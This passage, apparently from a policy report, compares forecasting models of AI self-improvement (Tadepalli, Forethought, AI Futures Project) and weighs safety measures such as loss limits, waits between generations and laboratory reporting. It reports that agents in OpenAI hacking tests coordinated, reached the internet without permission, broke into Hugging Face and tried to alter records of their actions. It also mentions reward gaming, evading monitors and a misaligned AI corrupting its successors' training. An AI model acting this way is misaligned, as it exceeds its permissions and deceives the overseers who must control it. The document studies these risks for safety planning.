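Tadepalli makes the most careful attempt so far to estimate two of these quantities side by side. The paper starts from a weakness in Jones's law, which implies that enough weak researchers can substitute for any strong one. Taken literally, the law means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

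Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, which is close to what this report calls generality within AI research. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. With human staff and chips fixed, total research output can't exceed either of these limits:

- L + X
- L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

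L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in researcher equivalents, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to 1,000 more. Unless AI becomes more efficient, the laboratory's output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Now suppose AI labour is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks. Output can then reach at most 5.9 times what the people would produce alone, because they must still do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

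A self-sustaining acceleration needs both limits to keep rising fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, each of which has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

### How time horizons stand in for the share of tasks

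Tadepalli takes efficiency growth from published estimates, but nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizon. This method orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, on the assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. If we know how working hours are spread across short and long tasks, we can calculate how much more work is automated as the horizon grows.

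Tadepalli estimates that spread from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. For T above four hours, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T is roughly proportional to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon in that range therefore automates about 60% of the work people still do.

METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. On these figures, better software alone shrinks the human-only share to about a third of its size each year.

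The data on long tasks is the weakest part of this conversion. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four would make each doubling automate 30% of the remaining work, and data from METR's trial with open-source developers would raise the figure to 73%. At the recent pace, the best models' horizons would have passed 18.5 hours during 2026, so the method now depends on extrapolating to tasks longer than any that METR timed. METR's tasks are also automatically scored and clearly scoped, unlike much of AI research.

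### Results, and the number that both estimates share

Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns. Both exceed 1, but the efficiency estimate only slightly. The paper then draws each input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
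| Neither met | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are rough and come from past AI development. The finding that efficiency is probably the bottleneck is more reliable. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

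Both returns have the growth in research effort as their denominator, so an error in that figure raises or lowers both. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. With their figure, efficiency returns fall to 0.84 and capability returns to 2.7, and the efficiency condition is no longer met. If effort grew 1.9-fold a year, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the returns would be 1.4 and 4.6. The ratio between the returns is the same in all three cases, which is one reason to trust the finding about the bottleneck more than the 49%.

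The shared divisor hardly affects the joint result in this case. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%, so multiplying them would give 48%, almost the same as the 49% Tadepalli found. Capability is usually so far above its threshold that the outcome depends almost entirely on efficiency. The shared divisor would matter much more if efficiency and capability were both close to 1.

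The simulation leaves out a second link. The 46% of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to software and the growth in efficiency both come from an estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have improved faster than researchers think, both returns are too low. Tadepalli draws the two inputs independently.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments. Chips in the model only run AI researchers, so a laboratory never has to wait for a training run to finish. If more thinking can't replace experiments, an explosion could fail to occur even when both conditions hold. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, and leaves other uses of compute to later work.

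The model also has no ceiling, and it represents better-than-human judgement about what to research only as higher efficiency. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it is unsuitable for studying full automation. Its data cover different periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025.

The choice of efficiency data matters even more. In Tadepalli's estimate, half the weight goes to the fall in inference compute needed for a fixed test score, and the rest is split equally among three estimates from training. One of those three counts only algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale, which come to 0.09 log points a year. Averaging the other estimates without it would put efficiency returns at about 1.26, while using it alone would put them at about 0.1. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips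 might be at either extreme, and nobody can say which until researchers measure how much past gains depended on increasing the size of training runs.

### Measurements that would separate the three

Laboratories could separate the effects of algorithms and chips by training four models, one with old algorithms and one with new algorithms at each of two sizes. The scores below are illustrative and use an ability scale on which ten times as much compute adds 15 points.

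| Algorithms | Small training run | Run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 115 |
| New, if they help equally at any size | 115 | 130 |
| New, if they help mainly in large runs | 103 | 130 |

In the large run, the new algorithms add 15 points in both cases. Only the small run shows whether a laboratory that had stopped adding chips would still get most of the benefit. Repeating the test with each year's algorithms would also provide evidence about the ceiling, since gains at a fixed run size should shrink as software approaches the ceiling.

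Researchers could use the same models to test generality by giving each pair trained with equal compute both AI research tasks and tasks that are hard to check.

Other evidence has to come from laboratories' records. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish, and the table shows which questions some of that data would settle.

| Data to publish | What it would help to estimate |
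|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | How much progress came from algorithms and how much from chips |
| Spending on researchers, experiments and AI inference over time | Growth in research effort, which both of Tadepalli's estimates use |
| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Whether total headcount is a fair measure of research labour |
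| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether gains would continue with a fixed stock of chips |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much one more point of ability adds to research |
| Results on real training problems for agents, people and mixed teams at different budgets | Generality within AI research |
| Use of AI on particular tasks, linked to a firm's output | Generality outside AI research |

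Anthropic could publish the ratings for each category in its task catalogue, data that no other company has. Tadepalli couldn't use the catalogue because Anthropic published only the totals. If Anthropic repeated the ratings every few months, forecasters could measure directly how fast the human-only share is shrinking instead of inferring it from time horizons.

If laboratories do only one of these things, they should measure efficiency at a fixed scale. This measurement would reduce the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results and help show how close the ceiling is.

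### Forethought's simulation

Until better data exist, a forecaster can start from Forethought's simulation, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025. It begins when a laboratory deploys AI that can do all AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed from then on. The simulation draws four inputs at random:

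| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. Davidson and Houlden assume that software used to double every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. After each doubling, the simulation works out how long the next one will take:

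next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. Later doublings eventually take longer, because r falls as software approaches the ceiling.

Each run produces a curve of software progress, which Davidson and Houlden compare with the recent pace of AI progress from software and chips together.

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
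|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60% and 20% for one year, and 40% and 10% for four months. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Their main conclusion is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times today's pace and might be more than 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

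The one-year results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. Software advancing at a constant six times its recent pace would achieve that in a year, and their inputs give a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. Ten years of progress would need a constant speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. The full simulation gives almost the same results, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out over four months, when constant speeds would give only a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten, compared with 41% and 12% in the simulation.

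The evidence for the initial speed-up is weak. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how much such an AI would speed up overall progress, and their average answer implied a speed of 10 for software. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, they got 28. Interviews about how people would work with less compute implied 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. All of these are guesses about an AI that did not exist, and they are far above the 1.3 to 2.1 estimated for Anthropic in early 2026, when people still did much of the work.

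The simulation draws r and the ceiling separately, although Forethought used one to estimate the other. If a distant ceiling also means a higher r, the simulation has too few runs where both are high or both are low, so it probably underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

One variant of the forecast allowed for the time it takes to retrain AI models, which barely changed the one-year results. Another modelled a gradual rise in AI help before full automation, which raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 17% to 32%, mainly because this variant started with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

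### Adding generality to the simulation

Davidson and Houlden represent AI's ability as a single number that measures how good it is at AI research. Ten years of progress in their results could therefore mean ten years' worth of improvement in medicine and engineering, or much better optimisation of training code and little else.

A forecaster can add generality by drawing a fifth input, the pass-through from AI research to broad abilities, relative to its recent level. At 1, a year's worth of progress in AI research improves broad abilities as much as it does now. At 0.3, ten years' worth of progress in AI research brings only three years' worth of improvement in broad abilities.

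The chance that broad abilities will gain at least three years of progress in one year depends on the pass-through. It is the 57% from Forethought's results if the pass-through is 1, and the 18% if it is 0.3. If both values are equally likely and unrelated to how fast research goes, the chance is about 38%. The two values are illustrative, but the gap between the results shows how much a forecast of broad progress can depend on an input that the original simulation lacks.

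If pass-through rises or falls during a run, the forecaster would multiply each step of progress by the pass-through at that step and add up the results. Each broad ability needs its own calculation, because a single average could hide the difference between fast progress in mathematics and almost none in laboratory biology.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is the successor to the forecasts behind AI 2027, the group's scenario of very rapid AI progress. The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates all of a laboratory's coding. In the second, it comes to match the best human researchers in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without people until it reaches superintelligence.

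The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. After that, faster coding helps less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. If better taste is the only source of progress, the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, produce a median case in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

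That 38% is comparable to two earlier figures. Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration hold in 49% of draws, and Forethought's range for r puts about 58% of its draws above 1. All three calculations hold computing power fixed. Their rough agreement offers limited reassurance, because they share much of their evidence and none uses data from a laboratory where AI does most of the research.

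| Model | What drives speed | Generality | Ceiling | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and the share of research tasks AI can do | Within AI research only | None | Fixed |
| Forethought | An initial speed-up, then r | None | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | Fixed |
| AI Futures Project | Coding, then research taste | A rough conversion from research ability | Included, but rarely important before superintelligence | Growing |

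The AI Futures Project forecasts general abilities, including AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, but says it calculates them "very roughly". A later 2026 update assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fixes the pass-through in advance, so the model can't show research ability improving faster than other abilities.

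The update also tests whether different data lead to the same forecast. It uses three methods to estimate when AI will automate coding, based on time horizons, the uplift that programmers get from AI, and the revenue of AI companies. All three give similar dates, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the estimates are only partly independent, because they use the same underlying model and the same people chose the inputs, although they tried not to look at the results while doing so. Their forecasts can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

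Adding detail also has drawbacks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that the December model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, and its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is late 2032. It has no ceiling and no measure of broad ability. It also assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate, which merges two quantities that Tadepalli keeps separate.

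### The cost of assuming independence

Links between inputs can greatly change the chance of a combined outcome, as the AI Futures Project's results show. Its model deliberately correlates how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at research taste, and some other inputs affect progress both before and after AI automates coding. In 17% of all simulations, progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's older AI 2027 model, compared with 35% of those in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027. A forecaster who treated early automation and sharp acceleration as unrelated would therefore underestimate the chance of both by about half.

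The same problem arises with speed, generality and ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to fast progress, general gains and a high ceiling. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Suppose instead that each still has a 50% chance overall, but general gains have a 70% chance if progress is fast, and a high ceiling has an 80% chance if progress is both fast and general. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%, more than twice as high.

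Fast progress could also make general progress less likely, because progress may be fastest where results are easy to check. If general gains had a 40% chance given fast progress, and a high ceiling had a 60% chance given both, the chance of all three would be 12%. That is almost the same as under independence, but only because the lower chance of general gains and the higher chance of a high ceiling nearly cancel out.

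In Forethought's simulation with generality added, the chance that broad abilities gain three years of progress in one year was about 38% when pass-through was unrelated to speed. That chance would fall to 25% if the faster half of the runs all had the low pass-through and the slower half all had the high one, and rise to 50% if this were reversed. The differences come only from how speed and pass-through are paired, because their distributions are the same in all three cases.

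A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of fast progress first, then assume it has happened and consider what probably caused it before estimating its generality and ceiling. If the cause was AI that optimises whatever is easy to measure, the gains are more likely to be narrow. If it was a new way of learning from little data, the gains are more likely to be general and the ceiling is probably higher.

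## Choosing a safety strategy for each combination

A forecast of speed, generality and ceiling helps with safety only if different forecasts would lead a government or laboratory to act differently. Five combinations would each lead to a different strategy. They differ in how much warning they give, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, and how far the leading laboratory pulls ahead of its rivals. The calculations below use the rates from the worked example at the start, where software would improve threefold a year without AI help and fast progress has a speed of 5.

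### Fast and general

Governments would have the least time to react if progress were both fast and general. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, calculates that once AI had taken over all AI research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. Progress that now takes a year would then take five weeks. The paper concludes that governments must prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

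Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. General gains would reduce this imbalance, because AI that is good at most things should also be good at safety research. AI agents have already found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. But many protections require physical work. Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

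The leader's advantage would also grow. If a rival is six months behind at the normal pace, the leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. With the same six-month gap and a speed of 5 for both, it is 16 times as efficient. If each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 ECI points, that lead amounts to about 18 points, which is more than a year's progress at the frontier.

Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack first. Inside a country, a would-be ruler would need fewer people's cooperation if AI did the work of officials.

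The most valuable measures here are those that can take effect immediately, such as limits agreed in advance, mandatory waits between model generations and the means to pause AI research in data centres. Measures that rely on learning from one model's failures before the next arrives are much less useful, because each new model is a bigger step.

### Fast and narrow

If the gains stay mostly within AI research and programming, general benchmarks and economic statistics will change little while laboratories change quickly, so the first signs will be in the laboratories' records. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that narrow progress would give society more time to respond, since AI could be superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it was superhuman at everything.

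That extra time would not help with the narrow abilities themselves, since AI that is no help in a biology laboratory can still break out of a computer network. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing.

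Safety research would probably fall behind capability research, because more of it is hard to check. Suppose AI makes easily checked work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If 90% of capability research is easy to check but only half of safety research is, Amdahl's law gives speedups of 5.3 and 1.8. These percentages are illustrative, but safety research would fall behind whenever a smaller share of it was easy to check.

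The leader would pull far ahead in AI research and much less elsewhere. With a pass-through of 30%, the 18-point lead would translate to about 5 points in other abilities. Monitoring AI agents, isolating them from outside networks and fixing vulnerable software become more useful. Rules triggered when a model reaches some score on a general benchmark would help less, because they would take effect too late.

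### Fast with a near ceiling

At a speed of 5, software with two orders of magnitude of room to improve reaches its ceiling in 10 months. A government could take that long to notice the change and draft a response. Its rules would still matter, because the new abilities would remain after progress stopped.

Safety research would fall behind during those months but could catch up afterwards, once models were changing more slowly. The leader's advantage would also be temporary, because a rival six months behind, with equally good AI help, would reach the same ceiling six months later. After that, the laboratory with more chips would have the stronger AI.

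Progress might then speed up again through better chips. Leaving regulation aside, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and 75% for software and chip technology together. Power would be more widely shared if chip technology were also involved, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have essential roles in the chip supply chain.

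A short delay helps more here than in the other cases, since three months is almost a third of the surge. Oversight of data centres also becomes more useful, because further progress depends on new chips. Keeping algorithms secret becomes less useful once rivals have found equally good ones. A government should not repeal its rules as soon as progress stops, because a laboratory may have exhausted only one research approach.

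### Slow with a distant ceiling

At a speed of 1.5, software would take about 14 years to improve by 10 orders of magnitude. Governments would have time to pass laws, see how they worked and amend them. They could also build up a system of permanent inspection. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest modeling it on two American agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the agency that supervises national banks.

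Safety research has its best chance of keeping up in this case, because there is time for experiments and public debate. But people may hand over AI research one task at a time and lose the skills needed to notice a problem. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors. Laboratories can guard against this by keeping some researchers in practice and having them regularly redo work that AI has done.

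The leader's software would be 2.3 times as efficient as that of a rival six months behind, a gap the rival could close. Over so many years, though, robots and AI might also speed up chip production. Davidson and colleagues think countries with a strong industrial base, such as China and the Gulf states, would then play a larger part.

Limits on the level of ability suit this case well, because the total gain could be enormous even though no single year's gain looks alarming. Emergency pauses and compulsory waits are less useful.

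### Narrow with a distant ceiling

AI could also keep improving for many years in fields where answers are easy to check, but much less elsewhere. Society as a whole would have good warning, but the fields where AI improves most would not. People in other fields who judge AI by its effect on their own work might dismiss reports of what it could do to computer security.

Whether protection keeps up depends on the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that attack and defence in computing are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, an AI that designed dangerous organisms would be far ahead of the factories and clinics that had to respond. Oversight of AI research would be hard to sustain because AI would keep producing algorithms that fewer and fewer people understood.

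A state could have a large lead in one field, such as hacking, without necessarily having better medicine or a stronger economy. Defences specific to each field, such as stockpiles of medical countermeasures, therefore become more valuable, while a limit on general ability would be poorly targeted. The forecaster should keep testing whether the gains remain narrow, because a distant ceiling leaves more time for someone to discover a way of learning from little data, which could spread the gains to other fields.

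### Measures worth taking in every case

Some measures are useful under all five combinations. Outside evaluators with good access to laboratories would help a government find out which combination it faces. Anthropic plans to give such evaluators about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff and to let them report incidents. Monitoring AI agents and testing them in isolation is also worthwhile at any speed, since agents broke into Hugging Face before AI had taken over AI research.

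Governments can also write emergency plans now that specify who may order a pause and how a data centre would carry it out. Little is lost if nobody uses these plans, and officials could not write them well during a fast acceleration.

More restrictive policies depend on the forecast, because each acts on a different variable.

| Policy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | The level of ability that pretraining may reach | The pace up to that level, and reinforcement learning |
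| Wait before a new model helps with research | Generation time | The gain per generation, and the ceiling |
| Cap on how much ability may rise in a month or year | Speed | Generality and ceiling |
| Limit on compute for automated AI research | Speed, and how far software can improve without more chips | Generality |
| Prizes, tax relief or compute for chosen fields | Generality | The ceiling |

### Limits on pretraining loss

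In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki places the next important range of abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain calculated that loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, a laboratory would get from 0.76 to that range in five to six months, compared with about three years at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

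Loss limits have one clear advantage over limits on training compute because they also account for better algorithms. A member of METR's staff made this point in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. The same newsletter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A dangerous ability might therefore appear before a model's loss falls to a limit of 0.70.

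Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections, which oaoage summarises:

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning.
- A laboratory can change its measured loss through the way it sets up training or formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining.

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ in ability, which supports the first objection. The third objection is the most serious because a limit could make things worse. A model trained by reinforcement learning can get a high score in ways its developers did not want. Lorica mentions a related concern from Anthropic that laboratories held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, then apply them all together when the limit rose and jump well past it.

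A common limit would also need a shared test set that outsiders keep secret, because each laboratory now tests on its own code. Even with that test set, the laboratories would still use different tokenisers.

Anthropic proposes combining measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It wants to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and suggests that embedded evaluators, independent testers and regulators could discourage manipulation. Combining measures would close the loophole for reinforcement learning only if a laboratory had to stay under every limit at once. If it could choose which measure to satisfy, three measures would be weaker than one. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful addition because it directly affects whether people could still notice a problem.

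### A wait between generations

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work to prevent risks can keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation. One is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The others cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government powers to slow development.

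The wait lengthens generation time. Adding a 75-day wait to a 150-day cycle makes the cycle 225 days long and cuts the number of cycles in a year from 2.4 to 1.6. The wait doesn't change the gain per cycle or the ceiling. It also doesn't change Burtsev's R, so it can slow a self-sustaining acceleration but can't stop it from sustaining itself. If R is 1.25, the effect of an improvement would grow by at most 44% a year instead of 72%.

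The wait has a much larger effect on short cycles.

| Cycle without the wait | Cycles a year without the wait | Cycles a year with a 75-day wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 2.4 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 75 days | 4.9 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 30 days | 12 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 1 day | 365 | 4.8 | 99% |

With a wait between generations, no laboratory could complete more than five cycles a year, however good its AI became. The wait would slow development little while generations are long, but would strictly limit it when self-improvement would otherwise accelerate most explosively.

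These figures assume that research stops during the wait. In practice, the laboratory would keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, 75 days of research with the old model equal 50 with the new one. The cycle then takes 175 days, and the number of cycles falls by only a seventh. A laboratory could avoid the rule by releasing many slightly better models, none "much stronger" than the last, or by improving the tools around an existing model. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

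Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. On a 150-day cycle, a 14-day wait reduces the number of cycles in a given period by at most 9%. Such a wait is useful for testing the procedure, but it gives safety researchers little extra time.

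### What laboratories should report

Chan, Winter and colleagues give governments three priorities: find out how much of AI research is automated, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare to adapt to one. Measuring automation would help somewhat in estimating speed, generality and ceiling. Ways to steer and constrain an explosion include the caps and incentives in the policy table and tools for verifying international agreements. Preparing to adapt means defending against misuse and preserving checks on power, for instance by giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help detect unlawful conduct by officials.

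They find that current reporting laws either do not properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify what to report. Their paper proposes a list of indicators. It draws on *Measuring AI R&D automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, for incident reporting and the funding of outside measurement.

| What laboratories would report | What it informs |
|---|---|
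| Returns to research, and how spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour | Whether speed would keep rising |
| How much compute, data and long training runs hold back progress | Speed |
| Tasks that remain hard to automate | Generality within AI research |
| Share of research contributions that AI produces | Generality within AI research, and roughly speed |
| Improvements in algorithmic efficiency | Speed, and the ceiling if laboratories measure them at a fixed scale for several years |
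| How people oversee AI in research, who approves its wider use, and incidents | None of the three, but how dangerous a given speed would be |

Nothing on this list would show whether the gains extend beyond AI research, so regulators would also need results from a set of hard-to-check tasks in other fields.

Anthropic already publishes figures on AI's share of its research, on the oversight of its agents and on its use of compute.

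### Objections to slowing the pace

Some researchers expect bottlenecks to slow self-improvement even without regulation. Lambert thinks that growing complexity and limited compute will keep progress closer to linear. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that the evidence on compute is mixed and that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress. If the sceptics are right, a loss limit would do little harm, because laboratories would take years to reach it. A compulsory wait would do more harm, because laboratories would lose weeks of help from the newest model in every generation, even though no explosion was coming. Reporting rules should appeal to these critics, because laboratories' records could provide evidence that they are right.

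Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable because the companies are proposing both the limits and the measurements. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on pacing name no outside verifier. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

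The charge fits some rules better than others. Audits and paperwork burden small companies most, unless the law exempts those far from the frontier, but a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier mostly burdens the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to take either position. A regulator can reduce the remaining risk by having outsiders do the measuring and by publishing the thresholds.

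A third group thinks these plans would slow development far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, as Häggström supposes, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks in total, and 75-day waits at most 15 months.

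Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

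This group is most persuasive if progress will be fast and general. At a speed of 5, a government that spends six months confirming a trend allows two and a half years' worth of ordinary software progress. If progress will be slow, an immediate pause would delay medical advances to avoid a danger that ordinary legislation could handle. Pachocki's position is between the two. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month.

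Governments can act before they finish measuring AI self-improvement. They can pass laws now that impose pauses and limits at a stated threshold, and set the threshold low enough to allow for late measurements. How low depends mainly on how likely they think fast and general progress is, because a late response would do the most harm in that case.

### Decision table

| Observations | Combination they suggest | Response |
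|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at a fixed scale rises faster over several generations, generation time falls, and hard-to-check tasks outside AI research improve as well | Fast and general | Apply the agreed limits and waits immediately. Pause automated AI research if monitoring has fallen behind. Begin talks between states. |
| AI research speeds up, but pass-through to other abilities falls | Fast and narrow | Isolate and monitor research agents. Fix vulnerable software. Base limits on ability at AI research and hacking, not on general benchmarks. |
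| Progress is fast, but each doubling takes more effort, laboratories converge, and new algorithms help only in larger runs | Fast with a near ceiling | Use short delays to prepare defences. Expect rivals to catch up. Watch new data centres, and keep the rules in case progress resumes. |
| Speed stays below about 2 and doublings do not get harder | Slow with a distant ceiling | Build permanent inspection. Set limits on levels of ability. Keep human researchers in practice. |
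| AI keeps improving for years at tasks that are easy to check, and other abilities lag behind | Narrow with a distant ceiling | Build defences field by field. Repeat the tests of generality with each new generation. |
| Measures disagree, or laboratories withhold the data | Unclear | Require disclosure and send in outside evaluators. Keep a wait between generations until they report. |
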